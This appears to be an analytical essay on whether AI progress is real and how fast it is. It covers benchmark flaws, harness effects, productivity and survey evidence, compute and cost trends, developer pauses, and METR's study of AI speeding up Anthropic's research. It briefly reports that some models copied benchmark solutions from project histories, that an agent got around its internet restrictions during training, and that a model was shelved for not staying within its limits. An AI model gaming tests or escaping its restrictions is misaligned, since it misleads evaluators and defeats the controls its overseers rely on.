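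Some of these broken tasks make models look better than they are, because their tests don't check the whole request, so an incomplete fix can pass. If 249 tasks are broken, the other 482 make up only 66% of the benchmark. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, so at least 105 of its passes were on broken ones. The engineers named incomplete tests as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. The other passes on broken tasks must have come from good guesses, memory or copying, or from tasks that weren't as broken as the engineers thought. Copying did happen. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models found the solutions in the projects' own histories.

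Even so, broken tasks can't account for the whole rise. The top score grew by about 417 tasks in eight months, and at most 249 of those could have been broken. At least 168 were sound, more than a third of all sound tasks. Some of the gains on sound tasks may also reflect memory or copying.

### Training for the test

Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble those in a benchmark without using the benchmark itself. This distortion is the hardest to document because companies rarely disclose what they train on, and the best evidence for it is indirect. WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, has unusual restrictions that developers may not have trained their models for.

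Such gains are real. A model trained on thousands of bug fixes does get better at fixing bugs, which is useful to many people. But its score doesn't measure general ability. Suppose a new training method adds 20 points on tasks with automatic checks and 2 points on everything else. If nine tenths of a combined index comes from tasks with automatic checks, the index rises by about 18 points. Someone who mostly does other kinds of work will see a gain of about 2 points on most of their tasks, and may reasonably conclude that progress has stalled.

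### One model, two scores

Testing a model requires other software, called a harness, to pass it the questions, store its output and carry out its actions. Changing the harness can affect the score as much as changing the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

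| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort without those features. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the one that scored 62.7%, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

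Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, but its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points, and the change of harness added another 37. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's own score tripled when it retained its reasoning and its history was condensed. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

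The right score depends on what you want to know. People who use Astra through OpenAI's products can benefit from its memory features, so the higher score may be closer to what they get. Measuring progress between models requires keeping the harness the same. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The difference between them also shows that a benchmark can understate what a model can do when the set-up is poor.

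Astra's efficiency suggests that it was working out the rules instead of trying moves until something worked. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many actions the median successful player needed on each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels. But unlike much of real life, the games have definite goals and always respond the same way to the same action. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

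### New mathematics

Unsolved problems avoid some of these difficulties, because there is no answer to remember and no answer key that could contain mistakes. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the 1970s. According to the conjecture, any network that stays in one piece no matter which single link you cut has a set of loops that together pass along every link exactly twice. OpenAI also says that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems, and the company has reported a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

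All of these claims come from the company that built the models, and they don't establish that the proofs are correct. For that, specialists outside the company have to check each step, or someone has to translate the proof into a formal language that a program such as Lean can verify. A formal check shows whether the steps follow logically, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

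If the proofs hold up, they will be strong evidence against the idea that models only repeat what they have seen, but weaker evidence about the rate of progress. A benchmark score counts failures as well as successes, whereas a company can announce only the one problem in a thousand that its model solved. To judge the pace, we'd need to know which problems the company tried, how much computing power each attempt used and how much help people gave. Mathematics is also one of the areas where automatic checking makes training easiest, so a model could prove new theorems and still be poor at running a project.

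### What software developers produce

Programming is the best field for comparing scores with real output because developers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer's activity before and after adopting an AI tool with that of a similar developer one year earlier, so that the comparison group wouldn't include people using AI undetected.

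The effect shrinks at each step from writing code to publishing software:

| What they counted | Change after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +180% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases | +30% |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and by a further 20% with agents that work alongside the developer. The effects also tracked the launches of major models. This is good evidence against the strong form of the objection, since newer tools helped people finish more software as well as write more code.

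It is less clear that people wanted the extra software. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the study found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether these apps are poor or whether good apps need more time to find users. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

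He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

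Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but estimates vary considerably by method. The simplest estimate of the average effect of adoption is 42%, while two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI give 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

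The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't double the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. But review suffered. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many changes, and the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. None of these figures measure how much the added code was worth to the company.

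He and colleagues found that AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks rarely include a company's own ageing code, so scores may be a poor guide to how much a model will help there. The researchers couldn't show that better models caused the gains. An invented release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real releases.

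### What companies report

Surveys of companies give very different results depending on how much benefit from AI the question requires. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. The other figures in the table come from news reports. Ta Nea's *CEOs* (2026) covers a survey by EY-Parthenon, while NDTV's *Just 13% Of Companies Getting Real Return On Investment From AI* and ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* cover two by the research firm Gartner.

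| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 1,719 people at all levels | AI has improved their own productivity | 80% |
| EY-Parthenon | 1,200 chief executives | AI was the top driver of their firm's productivity over the past year | 50% |
| McKinsey | the same people | AI has added something to their firm's earnings | 37% |
| Gartner | 2,002 technology chiefs | AI has added significant value | 13% |
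| Yotzov and colleagues | nearly 6,000 senior executives | AI has changed their firm's sales per employee in the past three years | 11% |
| Gartner | organisations | They have achieved the cost savings they wanted | 3% |

These are opinions, and many respondents can't be sure of them. In the EY-Parthenon survey, only 16% of chief executives said they had a clear, up-to-date view of what their AI spending returned. People also tend to overestimate how much time a tool saves them, so the 80% is probably the least reliable figure in the table.

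Many firms have adopted AI, but people spend little time using it. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the same research, reports an average of about 1.8 hours for US employees, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Even if AI made people 25% more productive during those hours, their total output would rise by only about 1%. The summary estimates the average productivity gain so far at 0.29%.

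The survey's three-year period also began around the launch of ChatGPT and ended before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so it provides little evidence about them. McKinsey's survey is more recent and harder to dismiss. The share of large companies using AI agents beyond the trial stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year, yet the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The share reporting a large effect also stayed at about 6%, which suggests that companies already benefiting did not gain much more.

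### What spending can show

Companies are paying for AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool grew from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. AI revenue also grew faster in 2025 than participants in the AI Futures Project's forecasting exercise had expected. Customers would probably have spent less if models had improved only at tests.

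But a payment shows only that the buyer expects at least that much value. Suppose a developer costs a company $12,000 a month. Spending $856 on AI makes sense if it raises the developer's output by about 7%, so the payment doesn't show whether the tool adds 10% or doubles output. Some buyers don't know what they are getting. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) describes an executive who inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had achieved.

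Revenue is an even poorer guide to the rate of progress. If 2% of companies buy a model this year and 20% buy the same model next year, its revenue grows tenfold even though the model hasn't improved. If the developer then cuts the price by 90% and customers use ten times as much, revenue stays the same, although the model has become useful for many more jobs. Steady payments from experienced customers are evidence that AI has some practical value, but we can't tell from them whether models improved faster this year than last.

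### Why the economic effects could lag

Previous technologies were slow to raise productivity because companies first had to reorganise their work around the new machines. Peck notes that factories took decades to benefit from electricity, and that in 1987 the economist Robert Solow was still complaining that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public lists resistance to change within organisations as an obstacle to its growth, though an AI company has an obvious interest in blaming its customers for slow growth.

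Other steps can also become the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a lack of the other. To see what this implies, suppose output depends equally on code, C, and on human review, R:

output = (½C^−3 + ½R^−3)^(−1/3).

If C and R are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the amount of code raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited amount raises it to only 1.26. These figures assume equal weights, and the study's own model has several stages. Once AI has doubled the amount of code, even a far better code-writing model adds almost nothing to output unless it also helps with review, though benchmark scores could keep rising.

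Reliability matters for a similar reason. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes. Checking an AI's attempt takes 20 minutes, and if the attempt is wrong the person has to do the whole job anyway. With a success rate of p, the average time is

20 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes.

At a 50% success rate, the AI saves only 10 minutes, and the job takes 50. The job takes 32 minutes at 80% and 23 at 95%. Further improvement saves at most 3 more minutes until the model is reliable enough for people to stop checking its work, which saves the remaining 20 minutes at once. How reliable it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A consultant quoted by Peck says that companies that might be liable for an agent's errors, such as banks, are not going ahead.

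These explanations are plausible, but people could use them to excuse almost any disappointing result unless someone sets a limit. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the three years after the survey, to about the end of 2028. If people are using AI for many hours a week by then and these firms still see no gain, slow adoption will no longer be a good explanation.

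Software should provide an answer sooner, because adoption there is already high. If human review time limits releases, they should rise noticeably once AI also does much of the reviewing. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated tools already reviewed 84% of changes by April 2026. New companies are another test, since they have no old procedures to reorganise. If they build everything around AI and still produce no more per employee than older competitors, the more likely explanation will be that scores overstate what the models can do.

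## How much of the progress is bought with more computing power and money?

According to published estimates, larger training runs account for between 30% and 60% of the progress at the frontier, and better methods account for most of the rest. The split matters because chips, electricity and investors' money may not keep growing as fast as they have. If they don't, the progress that depends on them will slow, even if researchers keep finding better methods.

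### Shrinking returns at a steady pace

Scaling laws usually take the form of a power law. Suppose that a language model's excess error, the part of its error in predicting text that better training could remove, is proportional to

C^−0.05,

where C is training compute. The exponent is in the range that OpenAI researchers measured in 2020. Ten times the compute then leaves 10^−0.05, or 89%, of the excess error, a cut of about 11%. The table shows what happens if compute grows 5x a year.

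| Year | Compute | Excess error | Cut over the year | Cut in error per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 92.3 | 8% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 25 | 85.1 | 8% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 125 | 78.6 | 8% | 0.07 |

Each added unit of compute reduces the error by less than a fifth as much as one added the year before, yet the error still falls by the same percentage every year. Returns have diminished from the start, so diminishing returns alone don't explain why progress should slow now.

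The pace depends on how fast compute grows. If growth dropped from 5x a year to 2x, the yearly cut would drop from 8% to about 3%, and if compute stopped growing, the cut would be zero. Halving the excess error takes about a million times as much compute, which is less than nine years away at 5x a year and 20 years away at 2x. (Small cuts in prediction error have often come with large gains on benchmarks, so these percentages don't say how much more capable each model is.)

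### How long compute can keep growing

Compute that grows 5x a year quickly gets expensive, because chips improve much more slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.3x a year, so a developer that wants 5x as much compute each year must spend about 3.8 times as much money as the year before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at around $500 million. If that cost grew 3.8 times a year, it would reach about $28 billion in 2028 and over $100 billion in 2029.

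So far, revenue has grown nearly fast enough to keep such spending plausible. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. But You and Bye also point out that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double it in a year. Developers can borrow or raise money against future revenue for a while, but only as long as investors expect the growth to continue.

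The world's supply of AI chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI finding that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or 3.3x a year. If training runs grow 5x a year, the largest ones will take up a growing share of that capacity. If the largest run used 1% of the world's capacity today, the largest run in five and a half years would need 10%. That leaves some room for growth, but developers also need chips for experiments and customers.

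Memory is one of the scarcest parts of that supply. AI chips need fast memory to hold a model while it runs, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million copies of a frontier model at once, or billions of copies of smaller open models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* says a shortage is likely soon if present trends continue, especially for agents, which must keep long histories in memory. Epoch AI expects access to frontier models to get more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller models, though it expects these to catch up quickly with today's best.

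Power and building sites are another constraint. In posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts that no data centre will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the earlier trend will resume by early 2028. Developers could still expand training runs during such a pause by installing better chips, training for longer or linking several sites, but it would be harder. Local politics could add to the difficulty. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

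None of these limits has visibly stopped the growth yet. The financial one looks the most serious to me, because a price that nearly quadruples every year will within a few years exceed what any company can pay, even if memory and power remain plentiful.

### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than its predecessor

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT model with about 100 times as much compute as the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Many people took this as a sign that scaling had ended.

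Epoch attributes this to OpenAI having found a cheaper way to improve its models. Most developers used to use about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on post-training, which is all the training that follows. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then made post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

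OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had. It was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

OpenAI's progress still came with more spending on compute. Epoch counts only the final training run, and it estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but more of it went into experiments.

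GPT-5 was not a complete exception either. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 5x a year, or 56-fold over the period, but some of the models that used the most weren't clearly better than their rivals. Training compute therefore explains less of the progress in those years than the 5x figure suggests.

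Epoch didn't expect developers to hold training compute down for long. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level in eight months, and any large increase after that would noticeably raise total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

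### How much comes from better methods

If compute grows 5x in a year and better methods make each unit of it go three times as far, the effect is the same as growing compute 15x with the old methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share of that progress is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 59%.

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency run from about 3x to 60x, which changes the answer considerably.

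| Yearly efficiency gain | Combined growth with 5x compute | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 59% |
| 6x | 30x | 47% |
| 16x | 80x | 37% |
| 60x | 300x | 28% |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The figure of about 3x covers pre-training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and other improvements to the finished model. Estimates of around 6x compare models on combined benchmark scores, which also reflect later stages of training. The highest estimates, 16x to 60x, track how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one.

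Matching an existing model usually takes less compute than being first to reach its abilities. Suppose that a frontier model takes 1,000 units of compute to train. A year later, another developer trains a small model on the frontier model's answers, a technique called distillation, and matches its scores with 20 units. If the small model would have needed 300 units without those answers, better methods account for only about a threefold gain out of the total 50-fold gain. Developers who want to copy existing abilities do get the full 50-fold saving, but it is a poor guide to how much compute the next frontier model will need.

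Training a small model for the test can also inflate the higher estimates, because the model can then match an older model's score with less compute without being as capable overall.

The efficiency of running finished models provides a partly independent check. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it improves about 3x a year, based on the falling cost of running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Competition keeps the price of running these models close to the cost of the chips, so the gain that remains after subtracting hardware improvements should mostly reflect better methods. The estimate is 3.22x on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives that figure a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x, so even the lower estimates are uncertain.

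For frontier models, a range of 3x to 6x seems most reasonable, which puts compute's share of progress at roughly half. If training compute stopped growing, progress on a logarithmic scale would then slow by about half. It could slow further over time, because researchers need compute to test new methods and many improvements help large models most.

If the best models' training compute grew only threefold in the two and a half years after GPT-4, or about 1.6x a year, compute's share of progress in that period falls below 30% even with the lowest efficiency estimate. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, which also suggests that the pace can change for other reasons.

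*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) proposed that a gain of only 2x every five years would show that algorithmic progress had slowed down. Even the lowest estimate, 3x a year, amounts to 243x over five years, which is far above that threshold.

### Gains that cost money with every answer

Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress depends on inference compute, which developers pay for each time someone uses a model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes it was built on. He separates the improvement at the same answer length from the further improvement when the reasoning model writes more, up to 30 times as much in one case.

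| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Reinforcement learning is also partly responsible for the results in the last column, because it taught the model to use longer reasoning well. Ord accepts this but is mainly concerned about the cost. A developer can spread the cost of training over billions of answers, but using 30 times as many tokens makes each answer about 30 times as expensive.

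Ord also doubts that developers can avoid this by doing more reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is half the first in log-odds, so matching the first would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning (100 × 100).

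Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had used so little reinforcement learning to begin with. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. By his rough conversion, it would take another increase that large to match the improvement from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next, so he expects further gains to come mostly from longer and more expensive reasoning.

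Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch's very rough overall estimate is that a given capability gets 5–10 times cheaper each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

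Epoch also considers the figure of 10,000 shaky, since it comes from slopes estimated from a few points on charts. It cites a study in which a newer reinforcement-learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. Ord's estimate describes OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025, when the company had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient.

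Epoch is right that the extra cost of any particular capability is temporary, but this doesn't fully answer Ord. If a new capability takes 30 times as many tokens and token prices fall by a factor of 5–10 each year, its cost will take about one and a half to two years to return to the old level. By then there will be newer capabilities, and people who want them will again pay extra. A developer that can't afford this will fall behind, even if last year's capabilities are nearly free.

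Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that models also use more compute because people give them bigger jobs. Suppose a model does a task that would take a person one hour for $3, and a task that would take eight hours for $24. The second task costs eight times as much, but the cost per hour of human work replaced is the same. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved.

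At a 50% success rate, each success takes two attempts on average, so the real cost is at least 6% of a person's, before counting the cost of checking the work. Even if that percentage began to triple every year, it would take two to three years to reach 100%. Inference costs alone are therefore unlikely to cause a stall very soon, at least for work that people are paid well to do.

Ord's argument is harder to test with ordinary benchmarks, because most of them don't account for cost. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he says he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising partly because of greater spending on inference. A rising time horizon is therefore consistent with his argument, and measuring progress at a fixed price would be a better test.

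### Cheaper capability, more expensive frontier

Gundlach and colleagues compared how benchmark scores rose over time with and without adjusting for cost, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged for them. On GPQA Diamond, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as progress overall. Adjusting for cost made much less difference on a mathematics test and on SWE-bench Verified, although they had only 21 data points for SWE-bench.

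So about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with more expensive runs. Newer models tend to be both better and more expensive, so the comparison can't prove that the extra spending caused the improvement. But the scores available to a customer with a fixed budget rose more slowly than the record scores, which supports part of Ord's argument.

Over the same period, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5–10 a year, while the price of running the newest frontier models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3–18 a year. Both trends can hold at once because the first tracks a fixed level of performance and the second tracks the newest models. The price of a high score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, but the price of a low score fell by a factor of only 1.7.

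*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in the average price per token for models of equal capability, about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The analysis combined 21,024 posted prices with an estimate of each model's capability. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from companies releasing better models at similar prices. The prices of existing models fell just 7% a year.

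| Source | What it follows | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early estimate | Price per token of models that reach a given score | 9–900 times |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a given performance on a task | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole benchmark at a given score | 5–10 times |
| Zhu | Average price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7 times |

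The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The first three follow the cheapest models at a given level of performance, which is what matters to a customer willing to switch. Zhu averages over everything on sale, including models few people would choose if they shopped around. The estimates also cover different periods. Epoch itself now considers its early estimate weak evidence, because it ignores how many tokens reasoning models use and can be skewed by models trained for the test.

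In Zhu's data, the price stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026. That could be an early sign that efficiency gains are slowing, but the uncertainty interval runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise, and half of the earlier decline came in two months when cheap new models arrived. Prices also depend on demand, so a chip shortage could keep them up even while methods improve. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which would be more useful, but he couldn't tell from his data whether it had risen or fallen.

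### When developers choose to slow down

Developers can also slow progress on purpose, and several did in 2026. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it planned to deploy, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. After an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

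Short pauses in model releases hardly affect public measures of progress. At 14 points a year, a two-week pause would leave Epoch's index about half a point below its trend, far less than the uncertainty in a single score. But if the leading developers released nothing better for six months, the index would be about 7 points below trend, and the chart would look the same as if technical progress had stalled.

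If developers are holding models back, their unreleased models should keep improving, which outside evaluators with access could confirm. Models from companies that haven't paused should also keep improving, and small models should keep getting better at a given price. If research continued during the pause, the next release should be an unusually large improvement. In a technical slowdown, unreleased models would level off too, and no unusually large improvement would follow.

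The difference isn't always clear, though. OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of a technical problem with controlling the model. If developers can't solve such problems, public models could stop improving while the companies' internal models keep getting stronger.

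## How much does AI speed up AI research?

The best public estimate, from METR's investigation of Anthropic, implies that AI has made the company's models improve roughly 1.7 times as fast as they used to, although the true figure could easily be 1.2 or 2.5. Anthropic's staff report much larger gains in their own productivity. Both could be right, because researchers who become several times as productive may still improve their models only a little faster.

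### How METR investigated Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. Anthropic also shared its estimates of how much AI was helping and its forecasts for a future model.

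The team saw test results for models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. This shows that the company controlled what METR could investigate, but it doesn't affect the estimate of pace.

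Before the project, METR thought a large acceleration was unlikely. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so a laboratory would need a remarkable increase in some other input to speed up much. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, though they still disagreed. Their estimate deserves a little more trust because it went against METR's expectations.

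### What doubled

Using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's simpler summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

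The interval covers only the statistical noise within one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged the increase to be about a doubling relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR gets a lower estimate, 1.4, when it uses models from all developers, and it offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is probably a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the broader comparison unfair to it.

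A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 15 points a year, but one unusually good model adds an extra 8 points halfway through the latest year. The score rises by 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual gain, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump. You need several models from after the jump to tell it from a lasting change, which is why the unreleased ones matter so much here.

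In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways to test other fits. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace matched the data quite well. If that is right, the pace increased, but by less than METR's main estimate. The 1.63 figure is much rougher than it looks, because dprkay used an AI model to redraw the charts and had to guess which family some of the unreleased models belong to.

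The unreleased models aren't necessarily far ahead of the public ones. On the same chart, two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of about 29 points a year. The unreleased models matter to METR's estimate mainly because they add data points after Mythos.

### Ruling out training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute could have caused it only if its growth rate had risen. If compute grew fivefold in each of two years, it contributed equally to progress in both, so it can't explain why progress was faster in the second.

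The rise in compute would have had to be enormous. Suppose that compute normally accounts for half of progress and better methods for the other half. If methods kept improving at their usual rate, compute's contribution would have to triple for the overall pace to double. Because that contribution is measured on a logarithmic scale, compute would have to go from growing fivefold a year to growing 125-fold (5 × 5 × 5). METR had data on the compute Anthropic used in each stage of training, so it could hardly have missed a change of that size.

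Even with training compute ruled out, factors other than AI could explain the acceleration. Anthropic might have hired better researchers, bought more chips for experiments, or found a training method that happened to work unusually well. METR thinks such factors probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80%, to AI, but calls this share a guess with substantial uncertainty.

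Outsiders have the least evidence on this question. Interviews and surveys suggested to METR that AI was doubling the pace of progress, but the results were hard to interpret. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now responsible for most of the speed-up. The public can therefore check much of the evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, but very little of the evidence that AI was the cause.

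### What an 80% share means

If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace. Eighty per cent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

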